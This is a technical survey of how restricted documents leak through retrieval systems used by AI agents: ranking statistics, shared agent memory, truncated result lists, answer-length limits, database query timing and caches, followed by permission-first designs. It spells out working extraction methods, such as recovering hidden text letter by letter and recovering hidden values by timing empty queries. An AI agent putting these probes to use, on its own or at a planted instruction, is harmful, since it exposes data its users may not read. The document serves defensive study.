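Suppose the sales agent searches for "Henderson severance" and is allowed to read two matching files, both of average length. File A contains "Henderson" three times and "severance" once, while file B contains "Henderson" once and "severance" three times. Of the 1,000 documents in the index, five contain "Henderson". Files A and B are the only documents containing "severance" that the sales agent is allowed to read, but HR may have more.

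| HR files that contain "severance" | idf of "Henderson" | idf of "severance" | Score of A | Score of B | Listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.20 | 5.99 | 6.44 | 6.65 | B |
| 8 | 5.20 | 4.56 | 5.79 | 5.62 | A |

The file that repeats the rarer word comes first. "Severance" is rarer than "Henderson" when the index has no HR files, but more common when it has eight. An agent that sees only the order of the results can therefore tell which word is rarer in the whole index.

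A user who can add files can also choose how common the comparison word is, and so find the point at which the order changes. Büttcher and Clarke showed that a user who may create 2,000 files can use this method to learn exactly how many files contain a given word, if the number is at most 1,000. If 11,000 files contain the word, the user can narrow the number to between 10,990 and 11,111.

Wang and colleagues briefly tested GitHub's website, which ranks results without showing scores. They searched for two terms and noted the order of two of their own documents. When they added one of the terms to a file in another account, the two documents swapped places. The same test failed on Orchestrate.io, which weighted words by their position in the query. An unusual formula can therefore defeat a particular test, but the researchers still expected that hiding scores would not be enough to prevent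 leaks in general.

### From testing a word to recovering the text

All these tests require the attacker to think of the word first. In 2005, Büttcher and Clarke suggested, but did not carry out, a way around this for search engines that rank whole phrases. Someone who knows three consecutive words of a hidden file could try every possible fourth word, keep the one that occurs, and continue to the end of the file.

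Espiritu and Cash recovered hidden text without any known starting phrase. They tested Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, which grew out of the same code. Both offer a form of autocomplete that finds words beginning with the letters typed so far. To score such a search, the engine by default adds up the idf of up to 50 words in the index that begin with those letters. The sum includes words that occur only in hidden documents, so the score of a permitted document can show whether any hidden word begins with, for example, "sev".

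This lets an attacker find a word one letter at a time. A random password of ten lower-case letters has 26¹⁰ possible spellings, or about 140 trillion. If the attacker can test whether the password begins with a given string of letters, finding each letter takes at most 26 tests, and finding the whole password takes at most 260.

Both products also have an optional index for searches that update as the user types, which stores runs of two, three and four consecutive words. The same test works on these runs, and overlapping runs can be joined into longer passages. Espiritu and Cash tried this on emails from the energy company Enron, a standard public collection, which they hid from the attacking account:

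| Hidden emails | Distinct words | Four-word runs | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 19 | 27,024 | 12 seconds |
| 10 | 410 | 721 | 560,884 | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 2,875 | 13,098 | 6.0 million | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 10,179 | 76,809 | 31.8 million | 6 hours |

At every size, the attack recovered all the indexed words and runs, with no false ones. Joining the runs was less exact. With ten emails, it produced long passages whose meaning was clear, but it mixed up where one email ended and the next began. The researchers call this part preliminary.

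They also describe their conditions as a best case for the attacker, who saw the scores and could add documents. The index had only one shard, and nobody else changed it during the attack. The largest test added about 1.9 million documents to an index of 1,000 emails, which an operator would almost certainly notice. On a busy index, other people's edits could change a count between two queries and mislead the attacker.

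The researchers informed both vendors in January 2026. OpenSearch acknowledged the report, and Elastic, which makes Elasticsearch, said it considered the problem a low priority. Elastic's documentation already states that document-level security, its feature for hiding individual documents, does not change the statistics used for scoring. A newer version of the page warns that a restricted user could "count how many inaccessible documents contain a given term".

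 That warning covers counts, but an administrator who read it would not expect a restricted user to recover whole passages.

### Two agents with one memory

Agents face the same problem when they share a memory, which is software that stores the notes an agent writes and finds them again later. Deng (2026), in *Entity-Collision*, describes an open-source agent memory called Engram. The paper is mainly about how well Engram finds notes, but an appendix reports a security audit. In the audit's examples, two agents, Alice and Bob, share one store, and each may read only its own notes.

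Engram searched everyone's notes twice, once by keyword with BM25 and once by vector similarity. It merged the two ranked lists and only then removed the notes that the requesting agent may not read. To merge the lists, it used reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and uses only each note's position:

fused score = Σ 1 / (k + position in the list)

The sum runs over the lists, and k is usually 60. A list that doesn't contain a note adds nothing to the note's score. The method is popular because keyword scores and vector similarities are on different scales, so adding them directly makes little sense. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memories, uses it by default, and the memory system in *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) merges four lists with it. Two of the method's three inventors, Clarke and Büttcher, had earlier published the warning about shared indexes.

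Hidden notes can change the result, as this invented example shows. Alice has three notes that match a request. Among these, her pricing note ranks first by keyword and second by vector, and her renewal note ranks third by keyword and first by vector. Bob has two notes that are close in meaning to the request but share none of its words. In the vector list, they rank between Alice's renewal note and her pricing note.

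| Alice's note | Keyword position | Vector position | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing, without Bob's notes | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.03252 |
| Renewal, without Bob's notes | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.03227 |
| Pricing, with Bob's notes | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.03202 |
| Renewal, with Bob's notes | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.03227 |

Including Bob's notes put the renewal note first instead of the pricing note. Engram then removed Bob's notes from the list but kept the new order of Alice's notes.

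Deng's fix removes other agents' notes before the merge and numbers the remaining ones from 1. In the example, the pricing note returns to second place in the vector list and to first place overall. Deng tested the fix with three sets of notes for Bob, and the order and fused scores of Alice's results were identical with and without them. Bob's notes did change the results in a control test with access control switched off, which confirmed that the test could detect a leak.

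The fix may still let Bob's notes crowd out Alice's. Each search returned a fixed number of candidates, five times as many as the agent had asked for. In the worst case, Bob's notes filled the keyword list and Alice got nothing, although she had matching notes of her own. As Deng describes it, the fix filters the candidates after the search has chosen them, so it would not recover the notes that were left out.

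### Other steps that used hidden notes

The audit found the same mistake in several other parts of Engram. One was query expansion, an optional step that searches once, picks prominent names from the best results, and searches again with those names added. In Deng's example, Alice had four notes, one mentioning Apollo and another mentioning Beta, and Bob had 20 notes about Apollo. When Alice searched for "notes", Engram took "Apollo" from Bob's notes and added it to her query, and her Apollo note moved up one place. When Bob's notes were about Beta instead, her Beta note moved up.

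A filter on those added names also leaked. It kept a name only if its rarity, 1 − df/N, was at least 0.5. Apollo appeared in one of Alice's four notes, so its rarity among them was 0.75 and the filter should have kept it. After Bob wrote 50 notes about Apollo, the name appeared in 51 of 54 notes, its rarity fell to 0.06, and the filter dropped it.

The reranker, which adjusts the order after the merge, gave a bonus to notes that mention the same people or projects as other candidates:

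bonus = α × (links to other candidates) / (most links of any candidate)

Here α sets the size of the bonus. Bob's notes were still among the candidates at this point, so they added links to Alice's notes and could raise the maximum that Engram divided by.

In this case, Deng did not observe a leak that Alice could have seen. Five of the eight tests compared the order and scores of Alice's results under different sets of Bob's notes, and they passed even before the fix. The test that failed looked directly at the reranker's input and found 15 of Bob's notes there. Deng explains that a rule protecting the top result hid the differences, and expects that a larger bonus or more links would make them visible. That is plausible but untested. The result shows a weakness of testing noninterference by comparing responses, because a step can use restricted data without changing any of the responses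 in the test.

Engram also leaked information when agents wrote notes. Before storing a new note, it searched everyone's notes for a near-duplicate and silently discarded the new note if it found one. Bob could therefore save a guess as a note and then search for it. If the note was missing, another agent had probably written almost the same thing. A separate clean-up step hid one of any two similar notes, even if they belonged to different agents.

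The most serious fault was that Engram mislabeled facts that a language model had extracted from notes. It stored them without an owner, so every agent could read them. Bob could search for a name and receive a fact from Alice's private note, which broke delivery safety itself. The fix was one line of code that copies the owner from the original note.

| Step in Engram | What another agent's notes could change | What failed before the fix |
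|---|---|---|
| Query expansion | The names added to Alice's query | 4 of 7 tests |
| Rarity filter | Which of those names Engram kept | 3 of 7 tests, all of them direct checks of the rarity figure |
| Reranker | The bonus for each of Alice's notes | A direct check of the input, but no test of order or scores |
| Clean-up of similar notes | Whether a note could still be found | 3 of 5 tests |
| Duplicate check | Whether Engram stored a new note | The test that Bob can find his own new note |

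All of these tests passed after the fixes. Deng built Engram for a single customer whose agents trust one another, and also found the faults and wrote the tests. The audit is therefore good evidence of how such leaks arise but does not show how common they are in other memory systems.

### Whether only positions matter

After the fix to the merge, Engram still computed BM25 scores using counts from everyone's notes. Deng acknowledges this but argues that the counts cannot leak, because the merge uses only a note's position, not its BM25 score.

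For a query of one word, this is nearly right. The idf multiplies every note's score by the same number, so it cannot change the notes' order, but the average length can, because it determines how heavily the formula penalises long notes. Suppose one of Alice's notes has 50 words and uses the query word once, and another has 200 words and uses it twice. The short note ranks first if the average note has 100 words, but the long one ranks first if Bob's long notes raise the average to 1,000 words.

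The argument fails for queries of several words. In the search for "Henderson severance", hidden files made "severance" more common, which reversed the order of A and B. Removing the hidden files and numbering the rest from 1 does not undo this, because A and B are already in the wrong order in the keyword list. Reciprocal rank fusion then turns those positions into fused scores. Vector similarity does not have this problem because it depends only on the request and the note.

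The main part of Deng's paper also gives a different description of the merge, in which Engram rescales the BM25 scores to between 0 and 1 and adds them to the vector similarities with a weight. If the software works that way, the size of each score matters as well as its rank.

Deng's three successful tests do not prove noninterference, which has to hold for every query and every set of hidden notes. A sounder fix would compute the BM25 counts only from notes the agent may read, as Engram already does for the rarity filter.

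### What an attacker needs, and what agents have

An attacker needs to see the scores of the results, or at least their order. Testing one word takes two searches, but recovering text takes far more. GitHub allowed 5,000 searches an hour when Wang and colleagues tested it. If a service counted every query against such a limit, the attack on 1,000 emails would take about 265 days, but the attack on a single email would take less than six hours.

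Being able to add documents usually helps an attacker, who then knows exactly what they contain and can use them for comparison, but it isn't always necessary. For example, a sales agent that is already allowed to read the client's email can search for "severance" every morning. If the email's score drops from 2.96 to 2.72 overnight and no new file appears in the results, the word has probably appeared in a hidden file.

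Agents can often both add documents to an index and search it. They write notes to their memory, and drafts they save to a shared folder enter the index as soon as a connector picks them up. Agents also search often and rephrase their queries as part of normal work, so a few hundred extra searches may not attract attention. The agent's user could direct these searches, as could an outsider who plants instructions in a document the agent reads.

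None of these studies demonstrated the leak end to end through a language model. Büttcher and Clarke, Wang and colleagues, and Espiritu and Cash assumed or used an attacker who reads the search results directly. Deng tested what the memory returned, not what a model wrote after reading it.

A model could make the attack harder or leave it unchanged, depending on how it receives the results. Many systems put only the documents' text into the prompt, not their scores. A user who can only chat with the agent would have to ask for the documents in order, and the model might rearrange or summarise them. An agent that runs its own code can call the search tool and compare the exact results, including scores if the tool returns them.

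The order can also affect the agent's answer even if no one asks about the order. If the token budget has room for only one of Alice's notes, Bob's hidden notes determine whether her agent reads the one about pricing or the one about the renewal.

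## What missing results, response limits and timing reveal

A list of search results can reveal that hidden documents exist by being too short. This happens when software cuts the list to its final length before removing the forbidden results.

### Cutting the list before checking it

Suppose the sales agent asks a vector search for the five passages closest in meaning to "Henderson redundancies". These are the best matches in the whole collection:

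| Position | Passage | May sales read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HR redundancy plan | No |
| 2 | Notes of an HR meeting | No |
| 3 | Email from Henderson | Yes |
| 4 | HR severance estimate | No |
| 5 | Henderson contract | Yes |
| 6, 7, 8 | Other client files | Yes |

If the software filters first, the agent receives five passages, from positions 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. If it takes the top five and then removes the three HR passages, the agent receives two.

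A token budget has the same effect. Mouzouni's sample budget of 8,000 tokens holds sixteen passages of 500 tokens. If the software packs sixteen and then removes six forbidden ones, ten arrive, and the unused 3,000 tokens show roughly how much text it removed. The Context Kubernetes prototype avoids this by removing forbidden units before it applies the budget, but Mouzouni still lists side channels through ranking and truncation as an open problem.

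A short list of results can reveal that the software removed others, depending on the type of search. A keyword search may return two results because only two files contain the word. A vector search ranks every passage, however weak the match. Unless it has a minimum score, it can always fill a list of five from a collection with at least five permitted passages, so a list of two means that the software removed something.

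If the search tool lets the agent choose the number of results, the agent can also work out where the hidden passages ranked. It asks for one result, then two, and so on up to eight, and receives 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 passages. The number does not rise at positions 1, 2 and 4, so those positions hold hidden passages. The agent then knows that the company has two restricted passages that match "Henderson redundancies" more closely than anything sales may read. It can narrow down what they are about by trying other wordings.

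### Permitted results that never arrive

Cutting first also means the agent misses documents it was entitled to. In the example, it never receives the client files at positions 6, 7 and 8 because HR passages took their places. Engram's worst case, in which one agent's notes crowded out another's, was the same effect.

This displacement breaks noninterference even if nobody counts the results. If HR deletes its redundancy plan, the file at position 6 moves up to position 5 and reaches the sales agent, whose answer to the same question may then change.

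A common remedy is to over-fetch, which means retrieving more candidates than the agent needs, removing the forbidden ones and keeping the best of the rest. Suppose the agent wants k results, the software retrieves α times as many, and a share h of those candidates is hidden. The list comes up short when

(1 − h) × αk < k, or h > 1 − 1/α

Without over-fetching, α is 1 and one hidden candidate is enough. With twice as many candidates, more than half must be hidden, and with four times as many, more than three quarters.

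Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, measured how often this happens. Their system hides new documents that nobody has vetted in time, but its filter works the same way as one that restricts documents by role. They hid 30% of a collection in three patterns: at random, in clusters of similar meaning, and, as a deliberate worst case, around the test queries.

| | Random | Clustered | Around the queries |
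|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct results found, no over-fetching | 70% | 68% | 38% |
| Queries with a short list, twice the candidates | 0.7% | 8% | 26% |
| Queries with a short list, four times the candidates | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Access rules rarely hide documents at random. HR files, for example, cover related subjects, so a question about one of those subjects finds many of them, and someone looking for hidden files will ask such questions. The two right-hand columns are therefore better guides to access control than the first. Forbidden candidates can also be very common. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which retrieving documents first and filtering them afterwards exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of the basic queries.

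The zeros in the last row apply only to the collections that Xu and colleagues tested. According to the formula, a large enough group of hidden files on one subject can still empty the list. A short list reveals more with fourfold over-fetching than without it, because it shows that over three quarters of the candidates were hidden.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls filtering after retrieval the easiest pattern to build and the weakest. It judges the pattern insufficient alone for regulated data because nothing else protects a forbidden passage if the filter fails. The short result lists that filtering leaves are a separate reason not to rely on it alone, even if the filter never fails.

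### What nobody has measured in vector search

Xu and colleagues treat a short list of results as a loss of completeness, not as a leak. No published study seems to have measured how much a restricted user can learn from the number of results or the response time in a vector search with access filters.

*Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026), the closest related work, is about performance. It compared how three systems filter before, during and after a search, measuring speed and how many of the right results each system found. One finding suggests a leak that researchers could test for. When only a small share of the collection passes the filter, the Milvus database can switch from approximate to exact search. Adding HR files lowers the share of the collection that sales may read, even if the sales files stay the same, so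 it could trigger the switch and change how long a sales search takes or which permitted passages it finds. If so, filtering inside the search engine would not by itself guarantee noninterference.

### Empty answers, refusals and partial answers

Mouzouni warns that agents can infer restricted facts from the absence or shape of a brokered response, which is an answer that one domain gives to an agent from another. In the sample manifest, sales agents may query finance through a broker but may not query HR at all. A sales agent could therefore receive an empty answer, an explicit refusal or a partial answer, and would learn something different from each.

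An empty answer reveals the least if the system gives it both when no matching file exists and when every matching file is forbidden. But it does reveal something when the agent had reason to expect a result, as with the vector search that should always return five results.

A refusal can reveal that a record exists, depending on what caused the refusal. "Sales agents may not search HR" reveals only a rule, because the agent would receive the same message if the HR folder were empty. "You may not read the Henderson disciplinary file" confirms that the file exists. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on what agents with long-term memory may claim, gives the similar example of a message that denies access to someone's medical records and so reveals that there are records. When a record's existence must stay secret, the paper proposes giving the same reply whether the information is withheld,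 unavailable or unknown.

A partial answer can reveal the most because the permitted part shows where something is missing. Suppose finance returns Henderson's invoices for January, February and April, with the note "3 of 4 shown". The sales agent learns that a restricted invoice exists and can guess that it is from March. Removing the note fixes that leak, but the agent may still infer that an invoice is missing because the three it sees are numbered 101, 102 and 104. Noninterference does not cover this inference, because the numbers are part of documents that sales may read.

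A uniform reply doesn't indicate whether the agent should rephrase, ask for access or give up. But a clear reply that there is nothing to use may still be better than irrelevant passages. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested six agents on questions that their search tool could not answer. When the tool returned irrelevant passages, as it normally would, three of the agents declined to answer 24.4% of the time on average and gave wrong answers 64.5% of the time. When the tool returned a refusal instead, they declined 83.7% of the time and were wrong 10.5% of the time. The other three largely ignored the refusal. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate of declining rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. The refusals covered only missing answers, so the experiment did not test a uniform reply that also covers missing permission.

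### Why misroutes do not hide the signal

Misroutes also produce empty answers, as in the corrected Context Kubernetes prototype, so an agent cannot be sure that hidden files caused an empty answer.

This makes each empty answer weaker evidence, but the evidence adds up. Suppose, for example, that a request about redundancies comes back empty 20% of the time when HR has no file on them, purely because of misroutes, and 60% of the time when hidden HR files can also fill the list. An agent that initially sees a 10% chance that such files exist should raise it to 25% after one empty answer. After three empty answers to independent requests, it should raise it to 75%:

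(0.1 × 0.6³) / (0.1 × 0.6³ + 0.9 × 0.2³) = 0.75

Real requests are not fully independent, so the agent would need more of them.

If a router repeats its mistakes, it is also easier to interpret a change in results between days. When a request returns a client's email on Monday and nothing on Tuesday, and no one has changed the router's rules, the cause is probably a change in the documents or their labels rather than a misroute.

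### Limits on the length of the answer

The token budget limits what goes into the model, and many services also let the user limit the length of the answer. *BudgetLeak* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing the limit on answer length can reveal whether a particular document is in the collection.

The attacker already has the text in question, such as a patient's question and the doctor's reply, and wants to know whether the system's collection contains it. The attack has four steps:

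1. Send the patient's question with a limit of 10 tokens on the answer.
2. Repeat it with limits of 30, 50 and so on up to 270 tokens, for a total of 14 requests.
3. Compare each answer with the doctor's reply, both in meaning and in wording.
4. Look at how quickly the answers approach the reply as the limit rises.

Each increase in the response limit brings the answer much closer to the doctor's words if the conversation is in the collection, because the model can copy from it. Otherwise, the model relies on what it learned in training and other retrieved passages, so the answer improves more slowly as the limit rises.

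Li and colleagues built collections of 8,000 texts from each of four public datasets and tested the attack on 1,000 texts that were in each collection and 1,000 that were not. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker knows which models the system uses and has similar data, so they can build a copy of the system and train a classifier on it. On medical conversations, with Llama 3 as the answering model, this version was right 98.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the best earlier attack. A weaker version, which needs no such knowledge and sorts the texts into two groups by their scores, was right 86.0% of the time.

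The attack performed best when Llama 3 answered medical questions. The stronger version's accuracy fell to 81.2% when Mistral answered the same questions, and to 84.6% when Llama 3 answered questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset.

Accuracy also overstates what an attacker would learn, because half of the test texts were in the collection. If only 1% of the texts an attacker tries are in the collection, and the attack is right 98.2% of the time both for those texts and for the rest, only about 36% of the texts it flags will be in the collection. Li and colleagues therefore also report how many of the collection's texts the attack finds when it may wrongly flag only one in a thousand texts from outside it. With Llama 3, it found 42.9% of the medical conversations, 11.5% of the texts from a set of web search questions, and 1.6% of those from Natural Questions. These figures are rough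 because the test allows only one false alarm at that rate.

The attack is hard to notice or block. On the web search questions, three requests per text gave 94.0% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for all 14, but the share found at the strict false-alarm rate fell from 11.5% to 1.3%. Having GPT-4o rewrite every answer barely weakened the attack, which was still right 96.2% of the time on the medical conversations.

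The systems tested in BudgetLeak have no roles, and the search can give the model any document for any user, so the attack doesn't bypass a permission check. The document reaches the model, and the attacker learns only that it was there. If a company checks labels correctly, an HR file never reaches the sales agent's model, so changing the length of the answers can't expose it in this way. The attack is relevant when a system lets a model read material that the user may not see and relies on the model to keep it secret, for example when the model consults salaries to answer a question about a project's budget.

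### Hidden rows that take longer to reject

The strongest evidence on timing comes from row-level security in the PostgreSQL database, where access rules are attached to the table itself. In the other half of their study, Espiritu and Cash showed that a user can recover hidden values from such a table by timing queries that return nothing.

Their test database held a million synthetic patient records from 10,000 clinics, and each doctor could read only the records of one clinic. When a doctor looks up a social security number, the database takes three steps:

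1. It uses an index to find every record with that number, at any clinic.
2. It checks the access rule for each record it found.
3. It returns the records that pass.

If nobody has the number, the second step has no record to check. If a patient at another clinic has it, the database checks that patient's record and rejects it. The doctor gets an empty result in both cases, but the query takes measurably longer when there is a record to check.

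Checking the rule first is safer, but it often prevents PostgreSQL from using its index, so the database has to read the entire table. PostgreSQL's developers therefore allow some operations to run before the rule if they have no directly visible side effects, such as an error message that mentions a hidden value. Tests for "equal to", "less than" and "greater than" qualify, but their running time still depends on hidden records.

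Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison had already used the delay to test single values. Espiritu and Cash used it to test ranges. They checked for records with numbers in the lower half of all possible numbers, then in the upper half, and kept halving each range that contained any. With a billion possible numbers, about 30 divisions narrow the range to a single number.

| Method | Queries | Time | Numbers recovered |
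|---|---|---|---|
| Testing every possible number | 2 billion | About 70 hours (estimated) | 100% |
| Dividing ranges | 40 million | 150 minutes | 99.99% |
| Dividing ranges, 4 searches in parallel | 40 million | 42 minutes | 99.5% |
| Dividing ranges, 16 searches in parallel | 12 million | 11 minutes | 8% |

The last attack failed because its own traffic slowed the database and blurred the timings. The 40 million queries average about 40 per recovered number, so an attacker targeting one person would need very few. Espiritu and Cash also recombined the values into complete records by querying several at once, such as a particular number with a particular postcode. They rebuilt all 100,000 records in a sample in just over an hour.

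### How much noise the timing attack tolerates

The method needs accurate timings because mistakes accumulate over the 30 divisions. If each test is right 99.9% of the time, the search reaches the correct number about 97% of the time. At 99% per test, that falls to about 74%.

Other users' traffic made the timings noisier, but repeating the test compensated for this. With the database's processors 95% busy, a single test was right 96.4% of the time, and four repetitions raised this to 99.9%. Placing the attacker about 3,000 kilometres away made little difference when the database had little other traffic. The attacker compares two times that both include any constant delay, so only variation in the delay helps the defender.

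How the access rule found the doctor's clinic mattered more. In the main experiment, the rule looked up the clinic in a second table, which took long enough to notice. When the rule instead read the clinic from a setting in the doctor's session, a single test on a quiet database was right only 73% of the time, and eight repetitions raised this to 96%. On a busy database, accuracy with this rule approached chance.

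The experiment favoured the attacker in other ways. The data fitted in memory, the attacker connected to the database directly, and nothing limited the number of queries. The leak also depends on the product. In preliminary tests on Elasticsearch, Espiritu and Cash found no timing difference as reliable as the one in PostgreSQL.

### What the fix requires

Espiritu and Cash closed the leak in their test with two changes. They rebuilt each index to sort records by clinic first and by value second, and they rewrote the access rule so that the database can use the clinic to search the index. The database now searches only the part of the index for the doctor's own clinic and never reaches the hidden records. After both changes, the attacker's tests were right between 49% and 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With only one of the changes, the tests were still right every time.

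The fix suits rules that give each record a single owner. It is harder to apply to a document whose label lists several roles, because the document has no single place in an index sorted by role. Espiritu and Cash add that some rules are too complex to express this way. They also note that a table with many searchable columns would need many such indexes, and that queries become slower for staff who may see every clinic.

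These results show that a database can leak information even when it filters out forbidden records. Liu and colleagues credit row-level security and similar methods with eliminating leaks between tenants entirely, which is correct if a leak means retrieving a forbidden document. But the PostgreSQL attacker recovered nearly a million identifiers without retrieving a forbidden record, so a test that counts forbidden records in the results would have found zero leaks. Row-level security provided delivery safety during the attack, but not noninterference.

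An agent that writes its own database queries can do everything the PostgreSQL attack requires. The attack is harder for an agent that sends plain-language requests through a router, because the agent cannot choose exact ranges and the router's own response time varies. Nobody has shown the attack working through a router.

### Caches and other observers

A router can itself leak information through timing if it stores its model's classifications for reuse, as Mouzouni suggests, and reuses them across users. A sales agent could ask about "Henderson redundancies" and infer from a fast response that somebody had probably asked before. This reveals another person's question rather than a document, but the question may be just as sensitive.

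Software that runs language models often has a similar cache. When a new prompt begins with the same words as a recent one, the server can reuse earlier work and start its answer sooner. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes how attackers use this difference in response time to guess another user's prompt piece by piece. In a retrieval system, prompts contain retrieved passages, so a restricted passage in an HR employee's prompt could be exposed to someone who never retrieves it.

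The information that leaks also depends on who is observing. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) studies an encrypted vector search in which the observer is the server. The server cannot read the documents or the queries, but it can see which record identifiers each query returns. Over many queries, this reveals which records have related meanings, even without scores or a ranking.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, apply this idea to whole agents. They distinguish the private material an agent selects for its work from the part an outsider can recover from its visible outputs. Those outputs include the final answer, lists of evidence, the agent's instructions to its tools, the tools' replies and records of the steps it took. In their tests, attackers recovered nearly everything the agents had selected from memory. Systems that retrieved documents leaked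 often but usually only in part, and leaks through tools depended heavily on which outputs the attacker could see.

As in BudgetLeak, the material in these tests had already reached the model. The same outputs can also reveal the existence of material that has not, even when the system's reply is worded to hide it. A system may answer "nothing available" in every case, but an agent with access to the log entry "16 found, 6 removed" can still tell that passages were hidden.

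## Designs that keep the guarantee with a model in the loop, and what they cost

Most of the leaks through ranking, missing results and response times happen because the software includes restricted documents in the search and removes them afterwards. In a safer design, fixed code first works out what the requester may read, and the model then chooses and ranks only within that set.

As before, D is the whole collection, r is the requester's role and D|r is the part of D that r may read. If the router, the search and the ranking together form a procedure F that receives only D|r, the response is

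R(q, r, D) = F(q, r, D|r)

Two collections that differ only in restricted units have the same D|r. F therefore receives the same input for both and gives the same response, or the same distribution over responses if a model's output varies, so noninterference holds. Delivery safety also holds, because F has no restricted unit to deliver. Neither conclusion depends on how F works, so both hold even if F contains a language model that misreads every request or follows an attacker's instructions.

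The argument holds only under three conditions. The labels must be right, because they define D|r. F must have no other source of restricted material, such as a cache or a word count that covers the whole index. And the time taken to compute D|r must not reveal what was left out, as it did in PostgreSQL.

### The Henderson request with permissions first

Suppose the sales agent asks for "the Henderson context" in a system built this way.

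1. Fixed code reads the role from the session and looks up the domains that sales may read: clients, sales and delivery.
2. The router's prompt describes those three domains and no others. The model picks clients.
3. Fixed code verifies that the model's choice is on the list. If the model had answered "HR", the code would have rejected it.
4. The search covers only units whose labels include sales, and it takes its word counts from those units alone.
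5. The router ranks the results and cuts them to the token budget.
6. The permission check compares the label of each remaining unit with the role once more.

| Step | What it secures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Role from the session | The wording of a request cannot change the role | Someone else uses the session |
| Prompt and list limited to permitted domains | Restricted sources cannot affect the route | The model picks the wrong permitted domain |
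| Search and word counts limited to permitted units | Restricted units cannot affect scores, order or the number of results | A wrong label lets a restricted unit in |
| Truncation | The response fits the budget | A useful unit misses the cut |
| Final check | A bug in an earlier step does not deliver a restricted unit | A wrong label passes here too |

The employee called Henderson and the unpaid invoice never become candidates, so the request is no longer ambiguous. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, recommends the same order for agents that query databases. The access policy should narrow the list of candidates before the system shows a user an ambiguous name, and the model's output should not be able to enlarge the set of permitted data. If one permitted match remains, the system can accept it. If several remain, it asks the user, and if none remains, it stops.

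A single router prompt that lists every domain in the company can leak information despite the final check. If the prompt contained the line "Project Falcon: purchase of a competitor", a sales user might persuade the model to repeat it. Even if the model never did, the line could affect how it routes sales requests. By contrast, a fixed sentence telling staff to ask HR about pay reveals nothing, because everyone at the firm knows that HR exists.

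This design makes the agent less helpful when the answer to a question is in a file the user could get by asking for access, because the agent cannot point to that file. The permission check takes little time. In Mouzouni's prototype, a simple request took 81 milliseconds, most of it spent fetching files and classifying the request.

### Labels from the source system

D|r is only as accurate as the labels. After the April leak, Mouzouni concluded that labels should come from the system that owns each document rather than the connector that fetches it. A connector with a missing path would then still fetch the HR policy, but the policy would arrive with HR's own list of readers. Mouzouni also plans to apply the agent's narrower profile to reading, so that the permitted set contains only units that both the role and the profile allow.

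*Securing the Agent* labels each document when it enters the index, runs a second check at retrieval, and does both on the server. Developers can still build their own agents on top, but code on a user's machine cannot skip the checks.

This design requires separate work for every source, since a shared drive, a mail server and a sales database all record permissions differently. Copied labels also go out of date. A system can reduce that risk by rechecking permissions in the source system for the few units it is about to deliver, which adds a delay for each unit. If this check removes a unit, the list will be shorter than intended, but this happens only when a document's permissions have recently changed. The design also doesn't correct oversharing in the source system.

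### Filtering before the search

Pre-filtering prevents the leaks that come from removing forbidden results after the search. A search for five results returns five if five permitted ones exist, and hidden files cannot push permitted ones off the list.

To meet the definition, a system has to filter before every calculation that affects the response. Filtering only the documents is not enough if the word counts still cover the whole index, as they do in Elasticsearch.

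It can also make vector search slow. Most vector databases use a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours. A search moves through the graph towards vectors closer to the request and keeps a shortlist of the closest ones it has found. If four out of five vectors it passes through are forbidden, most of the shortlist is useless. The search then has to keep a longer list, and it can miss permitted vectors reachable only through forbidden ones.

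### Separate indexes and their storage

An index that holds only permitted vectors avoids this, but shared documents must then be copied into several indexes. If 400 of 1,000 documents are for sales only, 300 are for HR only and 300 are for both, one shared index stores 1,000 vectors. Separate indexes for sales and HR store 700 and 600, for a total of 1,300, or 1.3 times as many.

The storage multiple is much larger with more roles. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, generated access rules for three public collections and found that one index per role would take 5.3 to 15.1 times the storage. On a shared index, a role that may read one vector in λ needs a shortlist λ times as long. By their fitted formula, a query from a role that may read a fifth of the vectors in a million-vector index takes about four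 times as long as it would on an index built for that role alone.

Their method, VEDA, looks for a compromise. It first sorts documents into blocks, so that all documents in a block have exactly the same label. It then changes the blocks in two ways:

- Copying a block into another index uses storage, but every role assigned to that index may still read everything in it.
- Merging two blocks uses no extra storage, but some roles then have to search past documents they may not read.

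VEDA picks the changes that save the most search time per unit of storage until it reaches a limit set by the operator. Han and colleagues compared it with two earlier methods, SIEVE and HoneyBee, with the limit set at 1.1 times the original storage:

| Collection | Roles | Storage with one index per role | VEDA's speed relative to SIEVE | VEDA's speed relative to HoneyBee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
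| 1 million image vectors | 82 | 11.4 times | 2.2 times | 13.2 times |
| 2 million text vectors | 87 | 5.3 times | 5.6 times | 42.6 times |
| 212,000 book reviews | 64 | 15.1 times | 2.6 times | 8.7 times |

A tenth more storage is therefore enough to get much of the benefit. A variant, EffVEDA, lost little of this speed and sorted the million image vectors into indexes in two to four seconds, while VEDA took one to 22 minutes. Han and colleagues went back to one shared index with a filter for users allowed to read more than 80% of a collection.

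VEDA is designed for speed, and its merged indexes can break noninterference. It searches the fully permitted indexes first. It then briefly searches each mixed index, which holds both permitted and forbidden vectors, and continues only if the nearest vectors there, including forbidden ones, are closer to the query than the results so far. Suppose HR adds ten files about redundancies to a mixed index. A sales request on that subject then triggers the longer search, so the response may take measurably longer even though the filter removes all ten files. This follows from the published algorithm, but nobody has tested whether a user could detect the delay.

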